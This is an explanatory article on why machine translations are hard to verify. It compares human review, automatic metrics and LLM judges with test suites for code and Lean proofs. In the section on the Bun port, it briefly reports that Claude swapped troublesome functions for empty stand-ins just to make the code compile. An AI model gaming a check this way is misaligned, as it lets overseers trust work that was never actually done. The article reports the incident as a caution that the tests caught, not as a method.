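# Checking AI translations when no program can test them: human sign-off, comparison between models, and models judging their own work

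## What it means to check a translation

Machine translation (MT) is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. The software may be a dedicated system such as Google Translate or a general large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions, translate and do many other tasks. The original text is called the source and the translation is called the target. Google Translate alone handles about a trillion words a month, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. Many of its users presumably want a translation because they cannot read the original.

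Checking a translation means finding out whether it means the same thing as the source text. Unlike code, a translation can't be run against tests that pass or fail. Instead, people compare it with a human translation, score it with software, ask a model whether it looks right, or give it to someone who knows both languages. Sometimes they also require a named person to sign off on the translation and take responsibility for it.

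### The "once" label

"Take one tablet once a day" is a very simple sentence. A correct Spanish version is *Tome una tableta una vez al día*. A program that translated every word except "once" would print *Tome una tableta once al día*. "Once" is also Spanish for eleven, so the patient's label would prescribe eleven doses a day.

The sentence is invented, but the error is real. In 2010 the physician Iman Sharif and her colleague Julia Tse published a study of computer-translated medicine labels in the journal *Pediatrics*. They surveyed 286 pharmacies in the Bronx, New York, where 44% of the population spoke Spanish. About three-quarters of the pharmacies offered labels in Spanish, and nearly 90% of those used a computer to translate them, according to Fox News' *Drug label accuracy getting lost in translation*. Sharif and Tse then produced 76 labels with 13 of the 14 programs the pharmacies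 named.

Half the computer-translated medicine labels contained at least one error. The most common problem was a mixture of English and Spanish, found on 43% of labels, according to Pharmacy Times. The programs left some ordinary words untranslated, including "once", which means "eleven" in Spanish. AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, spanish-language medicine labels*, a summary on a US government patient-safety site, lists "eleven times per day" among the errors that could seriously harm a patient. Other labels had "by the little" for "by mouth" (probably a one-letter slip, *poca* for *boca*) and "two kiss" for "two times". ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* (2010) mentions a Spanish-speaking man who should have taken his two blood pressure medicines once a day but took 11.

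Nearly all the pharmacies said their pharmacists checked the printouts. But most of these pharmacies had nobody fluent in Spanish to do it, according to Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010). Their checks were therefore close to worthless for catching translation errors.

The study covered a small set of labels from one borough, and the programs are long out of date. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) judged that the best English-to-Spanish systems were by then close to flawless, and a current model would be very unlikely to leave "once" in a Spanish sentence. The example is still useful because a reader with no Spanish can see what went wrong and why the pharmacist missed it.

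### One source, many correct translations

Checking a translation by its resemblance to a reference translation, meaning one made by a competent person, is unreliable because a source text has many correct translations. *Tomar un comprimido cada día* ("Take one tablet every day") would be correct on the label, but it shares only one of its five words with the reference, *Tome una tableta una vez al día*. The dangerous version with "once" shares five of its six words, so a check based on resemblance would favor it over the correct translation.

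Modern scoring programs make this comparison less crudely, but a difference from the reference may still be either an error or just another way of saying the same thing. In *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) add that the comparison becomes more misleading as machines approach human quality, because the reference is itself only a good-enough translation.

The reference may also be wrong. Much of the evidence on this comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where many systems translate the same new texts and professional translators mark the results. They also mark the human reference instead of assuming it is correct. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examines three years of those marks. The human translation came first in five of the six language pairs from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024. Depending on the pair, between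 19% and 87% of the reference segments (sentences or short passages) had at least one marked error. Seven of the nine sets of human references contained source words that the translator had left untranslated, the same type of error as "once".

Human translations still beat machine translations for some language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translation ranked first alone for English into Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. For Icelandic it scored 87.5 points out of 100, against 77.6 for the best machine. The human translation reached the top group in six of the 15 language pairs that had one. The markers' own tastes in style may have affected these results. Still, a checker can't assume that the reference translation is right, and the meaning of "reference" has begun to change. For its 2026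 evaluation, WMT (2026) announced references made of machine output that people have corrected, or that software has selected and reviewed.

### Types of error and what they weigh

If resemblance isn't enough, someone has to look for errors. The most widely used system for recording them is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator compares the translation with the source, marks each error, and gives it a category and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score, so the translator doesn't have to decide whether a text should score 82 or 86. The table applies the main categories to the label. The severities shown are plausible, but another translator might assign some of them differently.

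| Error type | Spanish text | Meaning in English | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Tome una tableta dos veces al día | Take one tablet twice a day | Major |
| Untranslated text | Tome una tableta once al día | Take one tablet eleven a day | Major |
| Omission | Tome una tableta | Take one tablet | Major |
| Addition | Tome una tableta una vez al día con leche | Take one tablet once a day with milk | Major |
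| Terminology | Tome una gragea una vez al día | Take one sugar-coated pill once a day | Minor |
| Style | Sírvase ingerir una tableta con periodicidad diaria | Kindly ingest one tablet on a daily basis | Minor |

Under the usual WMT convention, evaluators deduct 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. But they deduct only 0.1 for a small punctuation error, and 25 for a passage so garbled that it isn't a translation at all.

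A label might read *Tome una tableta once al día. Mantengase fuera del alcance de los niños.* The untranslated "once" in the first sentence is a major error, worth 5 points. The second sentence, which means "Keep out of the reach of children", lacks the accent on *Manténgase*, a minor error worth 1 point. The label's penalty is 6, which WMT would report as −6. When WMT used MQM to score Japanese-to-Chinese translations in 2025, the human translation averaged −3.5 per segment and the best machine translation −4.4, on segments that usually had more than a hundred words.

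A leaflet with six missing accents also scores −6, though it would harm nobody. Some versions of MQM therefore add a third level, the critical error, often weighted at 25 points, for an error that changes the meaning in a way that could cause harm or makes the text unusable. The eleven doses are a critical error. But even a heavy penalty barely changes the average over a long document, and a patient takes the medicine according to the one line that gives the dose. The list of errors is therefore more useful than the score for judging whether a text is safe to use.

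What counts as an error also depends on the job. A wrong term can be fatal in a drug leaflet but trivial in a chat message. Customers increasingly send instructions with the text about tone, glossaries or which parts to leave unchanged, and WMT (2026) also counts failure to follow them as an error in its 2026 evaluation.

### Three kinds of checker

Among human checkers, only someone who reads both languages can compare the two meanings directly. If that person also corrects the machine's text, the work is called post-editing. On the pharmacy label, this checker would see "once a day" translated as *once al día* and would very likely notice that *once* means "eleven" in Spanish.

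Yet people who know both languages disagree a good deal about translations. In a test reported in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026), ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for a single translation had a standard deviation of nearly 16 points on average, so one annotator might give 85 and another 70. At WMT in 2025, the correlation between annotators' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic and 0.23 for Chinese, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found low agreement, and on some tasks LLMs agreed with the human annotators about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A bilingual check is the best one available, but it is a judgement, and a second reader may well reach a different one.

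Far more people read only one of the languages. The English-speaking pharmacist knows what the label should mean but can't tell what the Spanish means, and the one word they recognise, "once", looks reassuring. Such readers often use backtranslation, in which software translates the target text back into the source language. This helps only if the error is still visible in the backtranslation, and a program that copied "once" in one direction might copy it in the other. The Spanish-speaking patient can see that the label says eleven, and may find that strange, but can't know what the doctor wrote.

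Programs check translations in several ways. A Spanish spelling checker would accept *once* because the word is in the dictionary. Other programs measure how close a translation is to a reference. Quality estimation (QE) predicts how good a translation is from the source and target alone, so it works on new texts that have no reference. An LLM judge is a language model that a user asks to score a translation or list its errors. Like the bilingual reader, it can use both languages, and it costs almost nothing. However, a model that misread the source when translating may misread it again when checking.

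### How good the translations are, and where the errors hide

Machine translation in late 2026 is very good for the major languages. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, reached the top group in 14 of WMT's 16 language pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in 10. But quality varied enormously by language. Gemini scored 94.9 out of 100 for English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and 9.8 for English into Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. The human translation into Maasai scored only 9.6, and the annotators hardly agreed with one another, so the low scores may have had as much to do with the scoring as with Gemini's translation.

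Coverage of smaller languages has since improved quickly. LLM judges gave Tencent's translation model Hy-MT3, released in November 2026, a score of about 92 for translation between Chinese and 64 lower-resource languages (languages with little text to train on). Its predecessor had scored 64. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports early results on WMT's 2026 texts, in which an LLM judge ranked post-edited translations first and human translations from scratch only in the middle. The post-edited text may be better, or the judge may score translations higher when they stay close to the wording of the source.

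AI translations still contain errors. Tencent ran Hy-MT3 on 5,000 real-world texts, from medicine and law to sport, and had two LLM judges list the problems. They found a mistranslation in 31.8% of the outputs, a terminology problem in 17.9% and an omission or addition in 5.5%. These counts include both minor and serious errors, and no human confirmed them. Several larger models scored one to three points higher overall on the same texts. Still, only about 41% of Hy-MT3's outputs got a perfect score, and at least some of the rest very likely contain real errors.

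Such errors are usually hard to spot from the translation alone. One of the Tencent team's examples is a Chinese sports headline about a person named Xia Yuyu, who had moved the whole country. The older model took the name for ordinary words and wrote "The summer rains touched the hearts of countless Chinese people". An English reader has no reason to suspect that the headline was about a person. In another case, the same model translated an English headline about an exhibition game of ice hockey and dropped the word "exhibition". The Chinese translation reads smoothly, with no sign that the game didn't count.

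*Tome una tableta once al día* at least reads oddly, and an alert patient might have called the pharmacy. Clumsy wording used to warn the readers who depend most on a translation, since they can judge it only by how it reads. Fluent output has largely removed that warning. Colliander reports that experts also worry that errors become harder to find the more natural the text sounds. This is professional opinion, not an experimental result, but the reasoning seems sound.

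## What running a test provides that translation lacks

In an execution check, a computer tests an output and returns pass or fail, without anyone having to judge what the output means. Suppose a model writes a function that adds sales tax to a price. A test gives the function a price of $100 and a tax rate of 8%, and passes it only if the answer is $108. The person running the test doesn't have to read the function, or even know the programming language.

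The same function gets the same verdict every time, whoever runs the test. Running it costs almost nothing, so a developer can repeat it after every change. It is also independent of the model that wrote the function. If the model misunderstood sales tax, the function returns the wrong amount and fails, however convincing the code looks. (This advantage shrinks if the same model also writes the test, since it may put the same misunderstanding into both.)

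No check on a translation's meaning has all the advantages of running a test. Bilingual reviewers cost money and often disagree, and an LLM judge may repeat the translating model's mistake. This is because a program does something when it runs, and a tester can compare that with what it should have done, whereas a sentence has an effect only through a reader. The closest equivalent for a pharmacy label would be to give it to some patients and count the tablets they take.

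### The Bun port

Programmers who translate code from one programming language into another can run the result. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a popular program which he created for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the language Zig to Rust, whose rules prevent many memory errors. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking good, though he also describes several of its mistakes in detail.

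Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun is built to run. The tests therefore give Bun programs to run and check the results, which works the same way whatever language Bun itself is written in. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, lists the port under "conformance suites", which he defines as test suites designed to run against different implementations of the same standard. On one version of Linux, Bun's suite had 60,624 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between expected and actual results.

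When Claude finished the first draft, none of it worked. The compiler, the program that turns Rust code into something a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and Claude fixed them. Claude then used the failing tests as a list of things to fix. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and a day and a half later the Linux version passed everything. Sumner merged the new code (made it the official version) once the suite passed on all six platforms. He had read a good deal of the code, and the passing tests gave him a reason to trust the result even though no one person could have carefully reviewed a million new lines in 11 days.

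The tests also guarded against a shortcut Claude took. When Sumner asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. The compiler accepted these because an empty function is valid Rust, but a test that needed the function to do something would have failed. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he checked by hand that they were running.

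The port had a second layer of checking that was closer to reviewing a translation. At least two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw the changed code but none of the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, freed memory that another part of the program was still using. The reviewer could find this error without the Zig original, because using memory after freeing it is a mistake in any program. Mistranslations often can't be caught this way. *Tome una tableta dos veces al día* ("Take one tablet twice a day") is flawless Spanish, and only the source text or the prescription shows that it's wrong.

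Even so, 19 known errors got through the tests and the reviewers. Sumner found that most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but means something different. For example, Zig's *assert* evaluates the expression inside it in every version of the program. Rust's *debug_assert!* evaluates it in the version developers use for testing, but drops it from the version users normally get. One such expression also did necessary work, so a feature that worked for the developers broke for users. As with "once", Claude carried over something familiar that meant something else in the new language. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 errors. That is a small number for half a million lines of code, and it's hard to see how anyone could have got it so low without the tests.

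### What a program can check in a translation

A program can still check some things about a translation, such as whether its numbers match those in the source. These rule-based checks are execution checks in the full sense, since they take little compute and always give the same result for the same translation. However, they cover little of the meaning.

A second invented label reads "Do not take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours". The correct Spanish is *No tome más de 4 tabletas en 24 horas*. If the translation drops the "not", it becomes *Tome más de 4 tabletas en 24 horas*, which means "Take more than 4 tablets in 24 hours". The table shows six common checks applied to this label and to *Tome una tableta once al día*.

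| Check | What the program compares | Why the "once" label passes | Why the missing "not" passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Digits in the two texts | Neither text has any | Both have 4 and 24 |
| Dates | Dates in the two texts | Neither text has any | Neither text has any |
| Glossary | Whether "tablet" became *tableta* | It did | It did |
| Untranslated text | Target words against a Spanish dictionary | *Once* is a Spanish word | Every word is Spanish |
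| Formatting | Line breaks, bold type and similar | Identical | Identical |
| Length | Number of words | 6 in English, 6 in Spanish | 10 in English, 8 in Spanish |

A stricter program could catch "once" by flagging every word that appears in both the source and the target. But it would also flag "hospital", "doctor" and "oral", which are the same in English and Spanish, along with most names. After enough false alarms, whoever maintains the program would probably exempt words in the Spanish dictionary, and "once" would pass again. A program that could recognize number words would also detect an eleven in the Spanish and none in the English, but it would need some way to handle *una*, which means both "one" and "a".

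The missing "not" is harder to catch with a rule. A rule that the Spanish must contain *no* whenever the English contains "not" would reject *Tome como máximo 4 tabletas en 24 horas* ("Take at most 4 tablets in 24 hours"), which is correct. It would also accept some dangerous translations. "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better" should be *No deje de tomar las tabletas si se siente mejor*. Moving the *no* gives *Deje de tomar las tabletas si no se siente mejor* ("Stop taking the tablets if you do not feel better"), which passes the rule because it contains the same words.

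Even a simple check on dates can give the wrong result. An American expiry date of 03/04/2027 means March 4, but most Spanish speakers would read it as April 3. A program that requires the dates in both texts to be identical would accept a Spanish translation that keeps 03/04/2027 and reject one that correctly changes it to 04/03/2027.

These checks are still worth running. They take almost no effort, and a program will catch an error that a tired reviewer might miss, such as a 5 mg dose that has become 50 mg on page 212. But a pass rules out only the errors that someone wrote a rule for.

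### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

Tests for code have the same weakness in a milder form. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies long used to measure their models. The model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, 93 software developers helped select the problems, and three of them reviewed each one.

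The tests were still often wrong. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or description. OpenAI chose these problems because the model struggled with them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, about 16% of the full set would be flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%, and now labels the benchmark as flawed.

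The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of solving the problem. In one case the tests required a new function named *get_annotation*, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution with a differently named function would fail. This is the same mistake as marking down *Tomar un comprimido cada día* because the reference translation is *Tome una tableta una vez al día*. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked work that wasn't part of the described task. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

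OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass.

Code can also pass good tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems that AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written and that had passed the tests. It found that the projects' maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of these solutions, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Passing the tests was therefore a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept the code. The result doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, because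 they had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would.

Newer benchmarks try to measure what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. For the second version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and grading criteria for projects they maintain. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria cover things a good programmer would do without being told. For instance, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in neighboring code, the model should fix both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%.

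FrontierCode therefore addresses the limits of testing with a lot of expensive human judgement, written down in advance. Human solutions needed checking too. Cognition's reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted in 80% of the tasks, and its reviewers frequently found subtle flaws in those originals. WMT's annotators similarly found flaws in human reference translations.

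### Proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematics has the strictest check that a program can run. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that mathematicians leave it to software such as Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, there is very little reason to doubt that the conclusion follows.

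Somebody still has to check that the conclusion is the intended one. The blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A careless person might write this in Lean as a claim about all "natural numbers". That claim is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a properly formed statement.

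Lean would reject any proof of that statement because it's false, so someone would soon notice this mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more of a problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 in which the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with verified code could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been verified.

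How much a person has to check varies a great deal. Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but according to Anthropic, the only Lean that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A mathematician can check that line, which relies on a library that experts have already reviewed, and leave the rest to the computer. (Xena's author ran out of memory doing this and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic.) By contrast, the company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, in which about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the statement means. Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

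Comparing a line of Lean with a sentence in English is itself a translation check, and it takes someone who reads both. But Lean reduces what that person has to check from millions of lines to one line, or a few thousand. Nobody has a way to do this for an ordinary document, where every sentence has its own meaning that the translation could get wrong.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Checking a piece of work is sometimes clearly easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to find, and a computer can now check a version of it unaided. In both cases an exact rule defines what counts as correct, and the checker can apply it without understanding how anyone found the answer.

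Having such a rule seems to matter a lot for how well AI does a task. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own test of open-ended research by AI agents, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. One likely reason is that developers can let a model attempt a coding problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, which is much harder to do with a research paper.

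No program can verify a translation. Models still translate between the major languages about as well as professionals do, presumably because they have had a huge number of human translations to learn from. But without a program to check the output, even a user who knows that 95% of a model's translations are fine has no easy way to find the other 5%.

Checking a translation may not be much easier than producing one. A translator has to work out what the source means and then find the words for it in the other language. A checker also has to work out what the source means, then what the translation means, and then whether the two agree. The checker skips only the search for words, which is the part of translation that current models do most fluently. When the source is hard to understand, it is as hard for the checker as for the translator. The older Tencent model that turned Xia Yuyu into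 "summer rains" would be no help as a checker if it still didn't recognise the name.

Suppose a lease says that the tenant pays rent "bimonthly", which can mean either twice a month or every two months. Spanish has separate words for these, *bimensual* and *bimestral*, so the translator has to choose. A reviewer who sees "bimonthly" in the source and *bimestral* in the target can't tell whether the choice was right and has to look for clues elsewhere in the lease, as a careful translator would have done.

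Recognising the right word is still usually easier than thinking of it, and any attentive bilingual reader who compares the two texts line by line should see a missing "not". Rejecting a translation is also easier than approving one, because a single serious error is enough to reject it, while approving it means being satisfied that there are no serious errors, even in sentences that read well. The assumption that checking is easy is therefore most reasonable for obvious errors and least reasonable for final approval.

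Extra information can make checking easy again. A reviewer who has a payment schedule showing six payments a year can answer the question about the lease. A written condition such as "the tenant pays once every two months" lets anyone who reads Spanish accept *bimestral* and reject *bimensual*, even if they know no English. A condition like this, specific to one source text, is called a verification rule, and the *Last Translation Benchmark* uses this idea. Such rules can be much better than the mechanical ones in the table because they concern the meaning and allow any wording that expresses it. A person or an LLM judge still has to decide whether the translation meets the rule, so this isn't quite an execution check. But that question is far narrower than "Is this translation right?", so two people are much more likely to give the same answer.

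Someone who understands the source still has to do the hard thinking in advance, and can make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the tests for SWE-bench. A rule might require one particular word when several would do, or it might leave something out. For example, the rule about rent would pass a lease that dropped a "not" from the next clause.

Whether writing the rules is worthwhile depends mostly on how often someone will use them. Bun's developers built their test suite for their own purposes over several years, so it already existed when Sumner wanted to change languages. Similarly, a drug company could write 50 rules for a leaflet and apply them to every translation, into 30 languages and from each new model. That could cost much less than paying people to review every version in full. For a single letter that one person needs to read today, a bilingual expert would take about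 as long to write the rules as to check the translation.

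## Automatic quality scores measured against human judgement

Nobody writes verification rules for most translations, but a program can score any of them in seconds, with no preparation and at almost no cost. The score, usually a number from 0 to 100, is a prediction of how a bilingual person would rate the translation, not a direct measurement of its quality. Researchers judge these programs by how closely their scores match people's ratings.

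### How programs score a translation

The oldest scores still in common use measure overlap with a reference translation. BLEU, from 2002, measures what proportion of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in the reference. It averages the four proportions and lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference. On the pharmacy label, the dangerous *Tome una tableta once al día* shares five of its six words with the reference *Tome una tableta una vez al día*, three of its five pairs, one of its four triples and none of its three runs of four. With the standard adjustment for zeros, it scores 32 out of 100, while the correct *Tomar un comprimido cada día* scores 7.

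ChrF does the same with runs of up to six characters, so *tabletas* gets most of the credit for *tableta*. YiSi-1 and BERTScore compare words by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context. Words with related meanings have similar embeddings, so *comprimido* should get credit for *tableta*. But *una vez* ("once") and *dos veces* ("twice") also have similar embeddings, so a translation that confuses them may get credit too.

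Developers train COMET and MetricX to predict the rating a person gave a translation, using the source, the translation and usually a reference. COMET-22 was trained mostly on ratings that WMT collected from 2017 to 2019. Google's MetricX-25 was trained on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. Some of these are overall scores and others are based on error counts under MQM, so the input to MetricX-25 includes a label for the kind of rating to predict.

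CometKiwi is the QE version of COMET. It was trained on the same ratings but works without a reference translation. xCOMET also predicts where the errors are. It labels each piece of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error.

A general LLM judge needs a prompt but no special training. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried six main types of prompt for their entry to WMT's 2026 evaluation. They chose one that has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 give a score with no list of errors and no reasoning beforehand.

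A good explanation from an LLM judge is weak evidence that its verdict is good. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve LLM judges in seven languages, on answers to general requests rather than translations. Requiring written reasons didn't consistently bring the verdicts closer to people's preferences, and judges often gave coherent reasons for verdicts that people disagreed with.

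BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one translator's wording. COMET, MetricX and CometKiwi estimate the rating a person would give it. An LLM judge makes its own assessment, and the main reason to trust it is that its past assessments agreed with people's. None of these programs uses the translation to see whether it works, as a software test runs a function. If the annotators tended to overlook a missing "not", a metric trained on their ratings will probably miss it too.

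### How well the scores match people's ratings

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic scorers with human annotators. The scorers rated the output of about 20 translation systems for each of 16 language pairs. The organisers chose news, short stories, video transcripts and social media posts that were hard to translate. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors and then scored each translation from 0 to 100 (0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect). They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) for the other two.

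The table gives average results for the 14 pairs that had references. The "systems" column measures how far the scorer and the annotators agreed on which of two translation systems was better. The "passages" column measures how often they agreed on which of two translations of the same passage was better, or that the two were equally good. In both columns, 1 means complete agreement.

| Scorer | What it uses | Systems | Passages |
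|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge, no reference | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| YiSi-1 | Embeddings, reference | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| ChrF | Character overlap, reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| BLEU | Word overlap, reference | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| MetricX-25 | Human ratings, reference | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| COMET-22 | Human ratings, reference | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Human ratings, no reference | 0.53 | 0.48 |
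| Sentinel-cand | Human ratings, translation only | 0.57 | 0.49 |

LLM judges were the best at comparing whole translation systems, which is useful for a company deciding which system to buy. The passages column is more relevant to someone checking a single document. There, the LLM judges did worse than BLEU, and no method did well. A control that scored passages from the source text alone, and so gave every translation of a passage the same score, got 0.19. That should be roughly the share of pairs that the annotators rated equal. Tossing a coin for every pair would then get about 0.40, so the top score of 0.56 looks modest.

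Sentinel-cand, another control, takes only the translation as input, so it can detect clumsy wording but not a change of meaning. It still matched GPT-4.1 on passages and slightly beat CometKiwi. Much of the agreement with human judgement on passages may therefore come from how well a translation reads, which doesn't help detect a fluent mistranslation.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that BLEU and ChrF beat the trained metrics. They suggest several possible reasons, including harder and longer passages and a wider range of languages. Optimising for automatic scores also played a part. Some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest automatic score, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour them. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that had optimised for automatic scores,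 COMET's agreement with human judgements of systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77, matching BLEU's, which did not change.

Having a reference translation also helped. TASER, a judge that uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3, scored 0.55 on passages with a reference and 0.50 without one. New texts don't come with a reference, so the lower score is more relevant for most users.

Researchers built sets of difficult examples to find the scorers' weaknesses. On these, the scorers agreed poorly with people for lower-resource languages, showed systematic gender bias, and gave high scores to fluent text that had little to do with the source. Speech and social media posed another problem because the scorers got only text, while the translation systems' task came with audio and screenshots. For speech, the text was an uncorrected automatic transcript, so if the transcript was wrong, a correct translation of what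 the speaker said could look like an error.

GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are well behind today's models, which are very likely better judges. WMT presented the findings of its next evaluation at a conference in October 2026. *WMT26*, a page on the community wiki Machine Translate, includes the conference programme, which lists the findings on scorers under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This suggests that good scoring no longer requires a large commercial model.

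### Where to draw the line

To use a score as a check, someone chooses a threshold and sends every translation below it to a reviewer. In 2026 WMT added a task about this decision, in which scorers had to classify the translation of each passage as error-free or not. A translation counted as error-free if annotators had given it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors.

Suppose a scorer rates 1,000 sentences, of which 20 contain a critical error. The table shows possible results at four thresholds. The numbers are invented, but any imperfect scorer involves this kind of trade-off.

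| Review if score is below | Sent to review | Critical errors caught | False alarms | Critical errors accepted | Precision | Recall | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept everything) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 0% | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 8 | 22 | 12 | 27% | 40% | 0.31 |
| 75 | 100 | 14 | 86 | 6 | 14% | 70% | 0.29 |
| 90 | 400 | 19 | 381 | 1 | 5% | 95% | 0.16 |

Recall is the share of the 20 critical errors that the scorer caught. Precision is the share of its alarms that were real. Raising the threshold from 60 to 75 means reading 70 more sentences to catch another six errors, or about 12 sentences per extra error. Going from 75 to 90 means reading 60 sentences per extra error, which is well worth paying for in a drug leaflet but probably not in hotel reviews.

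Plain accuracy is a bad guide here. Accepting everything gives the right answer for 98% of the sentences, while the threshold of 75 gives it for only 91%. WMT instead ranks scorers by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that accepts everything. If TP is the number of errors caught, FP the false alarms, FN the errors accepted and TN the good sentences accepted, then

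MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

At a threshold of 75, the MCC is (14 × 894 − 86 × 6) / √(100 × 20 × 980 × 900) = 12,000 / 42,000, or about 0.29. The highest MCC in the table is at a threshold of 60, where 12 of the 20 critical errors get through. The formula doesn't reflect how much worse an overdose is than a wasted minute, so a company that picked its threshold by MCC could easily pick a dangerous one.

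As translations improve, a larger share of the alarms will also be false. If only 2 of the 1,000 sentences had critical errors and the scorer worked as well as before, the threshold of 75 would produce about 88 false alarms and one or two correct ones. A reviewer who has dismissed 60 alarms in a row may not check the next one carefully.

A threshold that works for one set of texts may not work for another. WMT warns against applying its cut-off of 85 to other scores without checking it first. Garland and Berger, who both work at translation companies, looked for a prompt whose MCC changed little when the threshold moved, rather than the one with the highest peak MCC. They had no marked translations for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 passages and damaged half of them with punctuation errors, missing or extra words, and bits of source text. They admit that this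 is nowhere near real data. Random damage is also presumably much easier to spot than a plausible wrong word.

### How far the annotators can be trusted

All these results treat the annotators as correct. But annotators often disagree, far more in some languages than in others, and this limits how good any scorer can appear. Suppose the annotators' errors are random and independent, and a perfect scorer always gives the average opinion of all possible annotators. Its correlation with any single annotator would be at most the square root of the correlation between two annotators. This maximum would be 0.9 if two annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.81, but only 0.5 if the correlation were 0.25.

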